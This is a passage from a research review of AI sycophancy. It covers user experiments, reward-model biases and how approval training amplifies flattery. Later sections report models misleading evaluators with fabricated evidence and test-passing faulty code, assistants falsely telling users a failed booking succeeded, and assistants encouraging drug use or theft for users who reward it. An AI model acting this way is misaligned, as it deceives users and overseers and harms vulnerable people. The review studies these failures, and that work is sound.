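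Frequent AI users' choices also converged more than other people's. Conlon and Schwardmann's discounting model predicts this if experience teaches people to expect sycophancy. Bo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much smaller sample. They scored participants from −100 to 100 on holding correct beliefs with confidence, and sycophancy lowered the score by about 22 points among lighter users of language models but only about 4 among heavier users. Heavier users may have learned to discount agreement, or they may be better at getting useful information from a chatbot.

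### Smaller effects and null results

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports null results for changed opinions and writing quality, but the objective chatbot may have made people doubt themselves more than the ordinary one did. In the first experiment, 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% with the ordinary one. This difference became uncertain after a correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056).

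In the second experiment, 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's feedback. Those with the objective chatbot added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, though AI grading showed no benefit. The emails were complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, which many adults can write without much help, so an assistant that withholds criticism has less chance to do harm there than in debugging.

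Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether advice changes a decision about money, but did not vary sycophancy. Some of the 572 participants acted as advisers. Others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, talking to another participant, or getting no advice. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none.

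These differences were not significant, but the data don't rule out a real effect. The 95% interval implied by the reported test runs from about £10 less to £1 more after AI advice than after no advice. Averages could also hide the effect sycophancy might have, because if an agreeable chatbot persuaded generous people to give £10 more and selfish people to give £10 less, the average could stay the same. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem by analysing people according to their initial leaning.

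The chatbot accommodated its users. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as for human advisers. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed the user's plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for humans. Maier and colleagues had worried that Cheng and colleagues' human comparison came mostly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. Their own result suggests that models are more agreeable than ordinary people, not just Reddit users.

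### Why the results differ

The clearest reason for the conflict is that the experiments compare sycophantic chatbots with different things.

| Experiment | Compared with | What it measured | Result of sycophantic or AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A chatbot that said the user was wrong | Judgement of one's own conduct | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Bo and colleagues | A chatbot that corrected mistakes | Success at debugging | Much less improvement |
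| Batista and Griffiths | Examples chosen regardless of the user's guess | Discovery of a rule | Fewer discoveries |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | No chatbot | Mostly paid decisions | Less extreme; more accurate where there was a right answer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic chatbot | No chatbot | Mostly paid decisions | No clear change in the gap |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | An objective and an ordinary chatbot | Opinions and emails | No clear difference in how often opinions changed or in writing quality |
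| Maier and colleagues | A human adviser or no adviser | A donation | No clear difference on average |

Conlon and Schwardmann's data show why a group with no chatbot matters. People who used the more sycophantic chatbot ended up about 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who used the ordinary one. If the experiment had included only the two chatbots, it would have seemed to show that sycophancy pushes people towards extremes. The group with no chatbot shows that the more sycophantic chatbot mostly failed to help. Cheng and colleagues' results might look similar with such a group, or they might show real harm.

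Comparing an assistant's advice with no advice helps people decide whether to consult one, while comparing a sycophantic assistant with a more candid one helps companies decide how to train theirs. In the second comparison, the evidence of harm from sycophancy is fairly consistent when people are debugging, judging their own conduct or making the kinds of decision that Conlon and Schwardmann studied.

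The type of task probably also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, so moral content alone doesn't explain why people became more self-righteous about their conflicts. Their participants could open with a ready-made message describing the problem, so the chatbot usually had enough information to contribute something new. In a quarrel, however, the chatbot gets only the user's side of the story. Any account of what the other person would say is a guess, and a sycophantic chatbot seldom offers one. The rule puzzle is hard for a different reason, because the user needs evidence that might prove them wrong and an agreeable chatbot is unlikely to provide it.

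A third possible explanation is that people say things in a survey that they wouldn't say if money were at stake. Telling a researcher "I was right" carries no financial risk, but a bad tax estimate in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could lose someone a bonus. This probably explains less of the conflict than the choice of comparison does. Bo and colleagues found a large effect on performance, not just on what people said. And in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot didn't drive people apart even on an unpaid question about how confident they were in their leaning.

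### Which chatbots users preferred

Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated replies that took their side 9% to 15% higher in quality. Participants also trusted the AI that gave these replies more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again after an imagined dispute or a live chat. In written comments, 7% of those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of those who talked to the critical one described it as objective or unbiased. Stanford University presents this as a sign that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, but it shows only that few people in either group mentioned objectivity unprompted.

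Conlon and Schwardmann got nearly the opposite result. Their participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of five) and less enjoyable (by 0.03 points), and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. For some participants, that last choice could determine which chatbot they got later.

The two results are consistent if people dislike disapproval but gain little from more approval than assistants already give. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* supports this reading. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective chatbot 0.7 to 0.8 points less respectful than the other three, but gave the ordinary chatbot much the same ratings as the two sycophantic ones. When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers on a test of common misconceptions, the objective chatbot finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60%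 for the ordinary chatbot and 9% for the most sycophantic.

Companies may already have settled near the level of agreement that users like. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but none did so as strongly as the more sycophantic chatbot in their experiment. They found no significant trend since 2024.

An early experiment suggests that users are less forgiving of sycophancy when they can catch the chatbot's mistakes. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), María Victoria Carro had people answer factual questions with a sycophantic chatbot or standard ChatGPT, then let them choose whether to keep using it. Participants could check the answers, and those with the sycophantic chatbot relied on it less and said they trusted it less. People discussing a quarrel can't check a chatbot's advice against a known answer, which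 may be why sycophancy does so little to lower their trust in it.

In two of these experiments, participants were not influenced more by the advice they trusted more. Maier and colleagues' participants considered the AI far more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but their donations were about the same with either. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

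### Praise alongside agreement

Several of these experiments combined agreement with praise, but a few results suggest how much the praise contributed. Conlon and Schwardmann had an AI model rate each conversation for supporting arguments, agreement and flattery. Choices converged less when any of the three was higher, with supporting arguments the strongest predictor and flattery the weakest. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that one-sided facts made people's political attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

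Cheng and colleagues' finding on tone looks like further evidence that flattery matters little. In their first experiment, half of the replies were neutral and half were friendly and informal, with openings like "Hey there". The friendly style had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to make amends. Sycophancy changed people's sense of being in the right by about two points, and the friendly style altered that effect only slightly (95% interval −0.51 to 0.38 points).

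However, the friendly style added warmth rather than praise. Even in the neutral style, the defence of the man who announced the pregnancy called him "thoughtful" and said he had handled things as cautiously as he could, while the criticism called his actions "poorly thought out". Praise therefore came with agreement in both styles, and some of the two-point effect could be due to the compliments. The experiment shows that adding a friendly manner to an approving or disapproving verdict makes little difference.

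The friendly style did affect trust. Taking the user's side raised ratings of the AI's integrity by 0.61 points when its replies were neutral, but this gain disappeared when they were friendly. Sun and Wang's participants were similarly suspicious of a chatbot that both complimented them and adopted their opinions.

Praise might also help by making criticism easier to accept, which Conlon and Schwardmann call the "spoonful of sugar" hypothesis. If so, they reasoned, an opposing argument should bring choices closer together when the chatbot also offers more support. They tested whether the effect of opposing arguments grew with the number of supporting ones, then did the same for objective facts, and found no support for the hypothesis in either test.

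But an argument can support a user without complimenting them. For example, in a task about how much work to take on, "the hourly pay is good" supports someone who is leaning towards more work. The tests suggest that extra arguments on the user's side don't make the opposing ones more persuasive, but they don't show whether a compliment such as "You've clearly thought hard about this" would. The analysis is also correlational, so the chatbot may have offered more support to people who were already reluctant to change their minds. Conlon and Schwardmann could test the hypothesis more closely by repeating the analysis with their flattery ratings, but only an experiment that randomly adds compliments to the same criticism would test it directly.

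## What human ratings and reward models favour

Training on user approval can encourage flattery only if people favour flattering replies, or if reward models trained on people's choices score those replies higher. Researchers have looked for both biases, but most of their findings concern agreement with users, which carries a different risk from praise.

If a user writes that reheating makes overnight rice safe, no reply can both agree and be right. Anything a reward model adds for agreement therefore counts against the truth. Praise can accompany either answer. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four replies to someone who has only asked how to store rice:

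| | Plain | With "What a smart question!" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Wrong advice | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The flattering wrong reply beats the plain right one, so a single comparison between those two would reward the error. But the flattering right reply beats everything. Training on these scores would make the assistant flatter people without giving it any reason to be wrong. An incentive towards error would appear if the compliment were worth more on wrong advice than on right advice, for instance because it distracted raters from the mistake. The quantity to measure is

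$$\delta = (r_{\text{wrong, praise}} - r_{\text{wrong, plain}}) - (r_{\text{right, praise}} - r_{\text{right, plain}})$$

where $r$ is the score. Here $\delta$ is zero.

### Two ways to measure a bias

One method starts with choices people have already made. Researchers label how the two replies in each pair differ, then use regression to estimate how much each difference mattered. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this early on with 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices that Anthropic published. They had GPT-4 compare the replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more polite, and fitted

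$$\Pr[A \text{ preferred to } B] = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are level. The weight $\alpha_i$ shows how much the feature counts when everything else is equal.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply people chose, though an authoritative manner was sometimes a stronger one. People also favoured truthful replies. A reply that had the advantage on only one feature would be chosen at most about 56% of the time. Together, the features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

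The features included friendly, empathetic and motivating, but not praise. If annotators liked compliments, the effect would be spread across those features and perhaps agreement. The formula also adds the weights separately, so it gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong.

The other method is to rewrite a reply so that only one feature changes, then see which version people favour or reward models score higher. This isolates the feature much better, provided that the rewriting doesn't change anything else. The drawback is that the comparisons don't come from ordinary use.

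### Valid and invalid claims

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether users' claims were valid before looking at which replies people chose. Their data came from HH-RLHF; Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries; and Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous replies. An AI grader placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

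| Dataset | Preferred reply more validating | Equal | Preferred reply less validating | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more validating reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is good judgement, since valid factual claims should be validated. For those claims, the gaps were 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points respectively. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement.

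That conclusion fits Community Alignment well, where the gap was −2.3 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims and −7.7 for unsupported claims that users made about themselves. It fits Chatbot Arena much less well. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured validation by 23.4 points, more than they did for valid factual claims. That estimate could be imprecise, but even if it comes from little more than 100 comparisons, the minimum for inclusion, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, which leaves it clearly above zero. The gap in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

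Who does the rating may be part of the explanation. Arena voters judge replies to their own prompts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that people who do this reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to share the misconception in the prompt. The researchers haven't tested this, and the three datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, users' thumbs-up ratings will favour agreement more than paid annotators' ratings do.

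The same should apply to praise, probably more strongly. An annotator who reads "What a smart question!" in reply to someone else's question has no reason to feel flattered. In HKUST's experiments, people who watched someone else receive a compliment formed a worse implicit attitude to the flatterer. Ratings from third parties may therefore understate how much users like being praised.

### When the user is wrong

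Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreeing with the user meant endorsing a falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that bulls hate the colour red, and compared replies to a user who stated one and asked for a comment. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

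The test was deliberately tough. The researchers generated 4,096 sycophantic replies to each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best one, while the bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% figure must partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. The "hardest" misconceptions were also the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so the reward model may have made the same mistake, which would be an error but not sycophancy.

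Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by keeping only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no view. They then had the user suggest either a right or a wrong answer. If the suggestion made no difference, each reward model would favour the user's answer 0% of the time when it was wrong and 100% of the time when it was right.

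| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

AllenAI's model is the clearest case of sycophancy. It was almost always correct when the user was right, but it favoured the user's answer more than half the time when the user was wrong. DeBERTa's results look more like confusion, since its accuracy fell from 100% to 60% even when the user named the right answer. Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models but still favoured wrong users' answers on nearly a third of the questions it could answer.

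Fein and colleagues tried to fix this by finding the direction in each model's internal activations that corresponded to agreement and removing it. This worked for simpler biases, such as length bias, but it couldn't reduce support for users who were wrong without reducing support for those who were right or causing some other harm.

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias in public reward models using prompts that contained a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

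They also worked out when human choices produce such a bias. It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement in most comparisons. If the choices fit the standard reward model described earlier, the agreeing replies get the higher average score only when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right] > 0$$

where $P$ is the chance that raters prefer a given agreeing reply to a given correction, and the average covers all such pairings. Suppose an agreeing reply narrowly beats nine corrections, with 55% of raters preferring it each time, but the tenth correction is so clear that 95% of raters prefer that one. The log-odds are about 0.20 for each of the nine narrow wins and −2.94 for the loss, so the average is −0.11. The reward model will favour correction on average, although agreement wins nine comparisons out of ten. A few excellent corrections in the training data can therefore do a lot of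 good. (A few irresistible pieces of sycophancy can do just as much harm.)

### People compared with AI judges

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) treats flattery mainly as agreement, defining it as "excessive agreement with user framing". The study used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For each question, GPT-4o rewrote a reply to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, then rewrote the result to remove the agreeable language. Comparing the two rewrites is better than comparing a rewrite with the original, because any general polish from rewriting affects both. Some praise got in too, as in the paper's sample reply, which calls a question about exercise an "insightful question".

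People preferred the sycophantic version about 50% of the time, so they had no preference on average, though with 100 questions the true figure could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra sycophancy did not make users like a chatbot more. Four reward models favoured the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority of raters on about 41% of individual pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The similar averages therefore don't mean that the reward models had learned which sycophantic replies people like.

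Three AI models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic reply roughly 75% to 85% of the time. AI judgements supplied part of the training data for Claude 2's reward model, so a company could end up rewarding sycophancy that its users don't particularly want. Because these questions asked for opinions, the results don't show whether the judges would favour a sycophantic reply that was factually wrong.

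Written instructions don't necessarily stop a model from favouring sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma choose between replies using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the assistant should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. One remedy the researchers tried was to forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviours, which is possible only when each of those behaviours has its own weight.

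A training signal can favour sycophancy even if no user has approved of it, because the marking criteria may reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, so this doesn't show how common such criteria are.

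### Public votes on tone

Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, so their votes are better evidence of whether people like praise. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an AI model to label the tone of replies. Those labelled "very positive", meaning extremely enthusiastic, highly encouraging or very cheerful, beat neutral replies 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

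These are raw win rates, and cheerful replies may have been better in other ways. Positive tone also predicted votes in a regression that included only tone and emojis, but formatting, which was left out, could explain part of that result. When Arena adjusted its rankings for tone, emojis and formatting together, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

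Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, analysed votes from the same site with a model that also accounted for each chatbot's scores on standard tests. Users still preferred positive replies to neutral ones, and they strongly disliked negative or tentative ones. Manner mattered more for practical guidance, such as how to store rice, than for coding. Caoui estimates that improvements in features such as tone, readability and formatting produced 44% to 47% of users' gains from newer models for practical guidance, while 71% of the gains for coding came from more capable models.

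A bias against tentative replies could let errors through even without flattery, because a wrong answer such as "The heat makes it safe" sounds sure. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy in picking the right answer fell by 22.6% on average when that answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

Positive tone is closer to warmth than to praise. Praise can be quite calm, as in "That is a strong, nuanced answer", and calm praise may be the more common kind. Vennemeyer and colleagues found in their study of excessive praise that models mostly praised what users had written or concluded, rather than their character or effort. They warn that general measures of sentiment may miss this kind of praise.

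### Votes on compliments

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, come closest to measuring a preference for praise itself. They took 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024 and had an AI model judge which reply in each pair showed more of various traits, one of which was complimenting the user. Their measure of how much voters favoured a trait works out as

$$\text{strength} = v(2p - 1)$$

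where $v$ is the share of pairs in which one reply showed more of the trait, and $p$ is how often voters chose that reply. It is the share of pairs in which voters chose the reply with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the one with less, much like the gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used.

The five most favoured traits were structured formatting (0.17), length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), giving examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Complimenting the user was among neither these nor the five least favoured. The highest value among the least favoured five was −0.03, for ending with a follow-up question, so the strength for compliments must lie between about −0.03 and 0.10.

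This rules out compliments as a main factor in the votes, but voters could still have strongly preferred them. If replies differed in compliments in only 10% of pairs and voters chose the more complimentary one 75% of the time, the strength would be just 0.05. A reward model trained on those votes could still learn to score complimentary replies higher. The analysis also doesn't separate right replies from wrong ones, so it can't estimate $\delta$.

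The table shows what each study measured. The studies that distinguish correct from incorrect responses concern agreement or validation. Only one study measures compliments on their own, and it does not distinguish correct from incorrect responses.

| Source | Feature | Separates right from wrong? | Who or what favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, regression | Agreement | No | Annotators |
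| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | Agreement | Yes | A reward model and crowd workers, sometimes |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Validation | Yes | Arena voters, even for some invalid claims; other annotators less so |
| Shapira and colleagues | Agreement | Yes | Reward models, on 30% to 40% of prompts |
| Fein and colleagues | Agreement | Yes | Reward models, on 24% to 63% of questions with a wrong user |
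| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Agreement with some praise | No | AI judges, but not people |
| Arena and Caoui | Positive tone | No | Arena voters |
| Findeis and colleagues | Compliments | No | Unclear; at most a modest effect on votes overall |

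## What training on user approval produces

Votes don't show whether people favour compliments, but suppose they do, at least slightly. What an assistant learns from their ratings then depends on how much they also reward accuracy and whether compliments make them worse at spotting mistakes. A small made-up example shows three ways this training could go wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a rater gives a reply one point if they think its advice is right, plus 0.3 points if it praises them. They always accept right advice, but they also accept wrong advice 40% of the time when it comes without praise and 50% of the time when it comes with praise. A wrong reply therefore scores 0.4 on average without praise and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 with it.

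| Advice | Plain | With praise | Gain from praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gap between right and wrong | 0.6 | 0.5 | |

Praise raises the score of every reply, so training on these scores favours praise. Praise also narrows the gap between the scores of right and wrong advice from 0.6 to 0.5, so training puts less pressure on the assistant to remove errors. But right advice still scores higher than wrong advice in the same tone, so an assistant that knows how to store rice still gains by giving the right answer.

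Training could also teach the assistant to praise users when its advice is weak. If the company subtracts 0.35 points for every compliment, a compliment loses 0.05 points overall on right advice and gains 0.05 on wrong advice. The highest-scoring assistant would then praise users only when its advice was wrong. To learn this, the assistant would need some sense of when it is likely to be wrong. If its advice is right with probability $p$, a compliment gains $0.4 - 0.1p$ points on average before the penalty, which is more than 0.35 whenever $p$ is below one half.

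Counting compliments before and after training is enough to test the first claim. Testing the second requires counting the errors that remain, and testing the third requires comparing how often right and wrong answers come with praise. The second and third claims also assume that praise lowers the share of errors raters catch from 60% to 50%, a drop that no published experiment seems to have measured for praise alone. If raters caught 60% of errors with or without praise, only the first claim would hold.

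### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when training makes a behaviour more common. In RLHF, the ideal balance between scoring highly and staying close to the starting model is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the starting model's chance of giving reply $y$, $r(y)$ is the reply's score and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes. Training multiplies the chance of each reply by a factor that grows with its score. In this idealised account it can't create a behaviour from nothing, only make existing ones more or less common.

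If a behaviour is either present in a reply or absent, its frequency changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p$ is how often the starting model shows the behaviour, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over replies with and without it, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. The change is tiny if the starting model almost never or almost always behaves that way. And because the scores sit in an exponent, hard training gives great weight to a few exceptional replies. Suppose agreeing replies always score 1, while corrections score 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Agreement has the higher average, so gentle training increases it. Harder training favours correction, because the rare excellent corrections come to dominate.

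The result holds for any behaviour, so it also applies to the raters in the worked example. Suppose the starting assistant is right 80% of the time, praises users in 20% of replies whether it is right or wrong, and is trained with $\beta = 2$. Praise rises from 20% of replies to 31.6%. Errors fall from 20% to 7.5%, but would have fallen to 7.0% if praise did not hide mistakes. Praise now accompanies 35.7% of wrong answers and 31.3% of right ones. All three effects appear, but the increase in flattery is much larger than the other two. So even if all three claims are true, approval training need not make an assistant wrong more often.

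Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models' average scores predict how often a model agrees with false beliefs. The scores favoured agreement over correction on 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers had another model write several replies to each prompt and let a reward model pick the best, which is a substitute for training that takes less computation. Choosing from more replies produced more agreement on prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less where correction did. A model also agreed with false beliefs more often after reinforcement learning than before.

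That last result is slightly odd, because correction had the higher average on most prompts. A few large gaps could have outweighed many small ones, or the trained model may have learned from a different reward model. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the supportive replies may have been more encouraging as well as more agreeable. The researchers obtained the two kinds of reply by instructing a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for an encouraging tone, which would weaken the evidence on agreement but make the result more relevant to praise.

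### Behaviour that comes before approval training

If training amplifies what a model already does, it matters when the behaviour first appears. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, ranging from models trained only to continue text to finished assistants. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured both how much the claim shifted the model's probabilities and whether its answer changed. Counting changed answers can mislead, because a model that starts out more confident will change its answer less often even if the claim shifts its probabilities just as much.

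Before any assistant training, every model deferred to claims in the prompt, and it deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But these models largely kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every trained version dropped correct answers more often than the model it came from, including versions that had only been trained to imitate examples of good replies and had not learned from people's preferences.

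This finding complicates the view, held by most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. Preference training may still make sycophancy much worse. But the models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues did not measure praise. Models could learn to compliment users in a similar way, first from the example replies that companies write or collect, and then more strongly when raters reward compliments.

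### Raters who cannot check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training a model on human approval makes people more likely to accept its errors. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. The table shows how often they approved work that was wrong.

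| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, about half the answers were right both before and after training, but the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. If evaluators had simply become more willing to approve any answer, their error rate would have stayed roughly the same, so the rise suggests that they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on answers in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

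Praise was not among the tactics that Wen and colleagues identified. The trained models invented more convincing evidence or picked helpful fragments from the passage, argued more consistently, and made subtler mistakes in reasoning. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. These tactics work on people who are checking carefully, whereas most of the theories about praise say that it works by making people check less. (An argument about a passage also offers few openings for a compliment, so the absence of praise says little about what a chatbot would learn.)

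Later work has made these results much less convincing as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that it left the passages out of the reward models' input entirely. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward depended only on how correct its answers sounded. When they reran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

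Wen and colleagues replied in a second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that many companies outside the leading labs also shorten their training texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulated people who don't have time to check a long source.

The critique is right that the experiment doesn't show what happens when a company trains a model properly. But the reply describes a common situation in public use, since someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice about rice has usually not checked it. If the raters in the worked example caught no errors, right and wrong advice without praise would both score 1.0, and the 0.3 points for praise would be the only difference the model could learn from. Chandna and colleagues themselves distinguish trained annotators from ordinary users, and accept that training on users'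 feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products.

### Thumbs-up and hearts

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained AI assistants on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, the assistant learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

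When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the assistant also learned to identify them from their descriptions, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the booking task, it lied specifically when an honest answer would have scored badly. Of all these experiments, this work comes closest to supporting the third claim, because it shows that training can confine a behaviour to the situations where it is rewarded. However, the behaviour was lying or encouragement rather than flattery, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected problems. They call one of their four settings unrealistic.

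Feedback from real users has since produced milder results. Han and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's assistant that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted heart reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public. A small weight increased hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Training for hearts also led some models to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

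Scores for helpfulness and safety fell as training gave more weight to hearts, though only slightly at the smaller weight. Safety scores fell because people rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a proper one. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the scores came from a reward model, and lower scores could reflect more factual errors or merely less useful replies. The experiment is good evidence that approval training makes an assistant warmer, but compliments and mistakes were not counted.

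Some developers have concluded that such signals are too easy to exploit. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chatbots for a consumer product, reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "have a good night" are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore learns to score these pleasantries highly. The paper calls them flattery, though they are closer to warmth. The model also learns to score a long answer above a clarifying question, because users tend to react only to the final answer. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This reduces the pressure to please users but doesn't remove it, because picking the best-scoring reply increased agreement in Shapira and colleagues' test.

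### Warmth without approval

Pleasant replies can also be less accurate for reasons unrelated to raters. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same, then trained five models to imitate the rewrites. Because this training used no ratings, the study tests the effect of a friendly style on a model rather than the effect of approval.

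The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average across tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when the user stated no belief but said they were sad. Training on cold, concise versions of the same replies led to no comparable loss of accuracy, so the training process itself was not the cause. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, with one exception, so a company that ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

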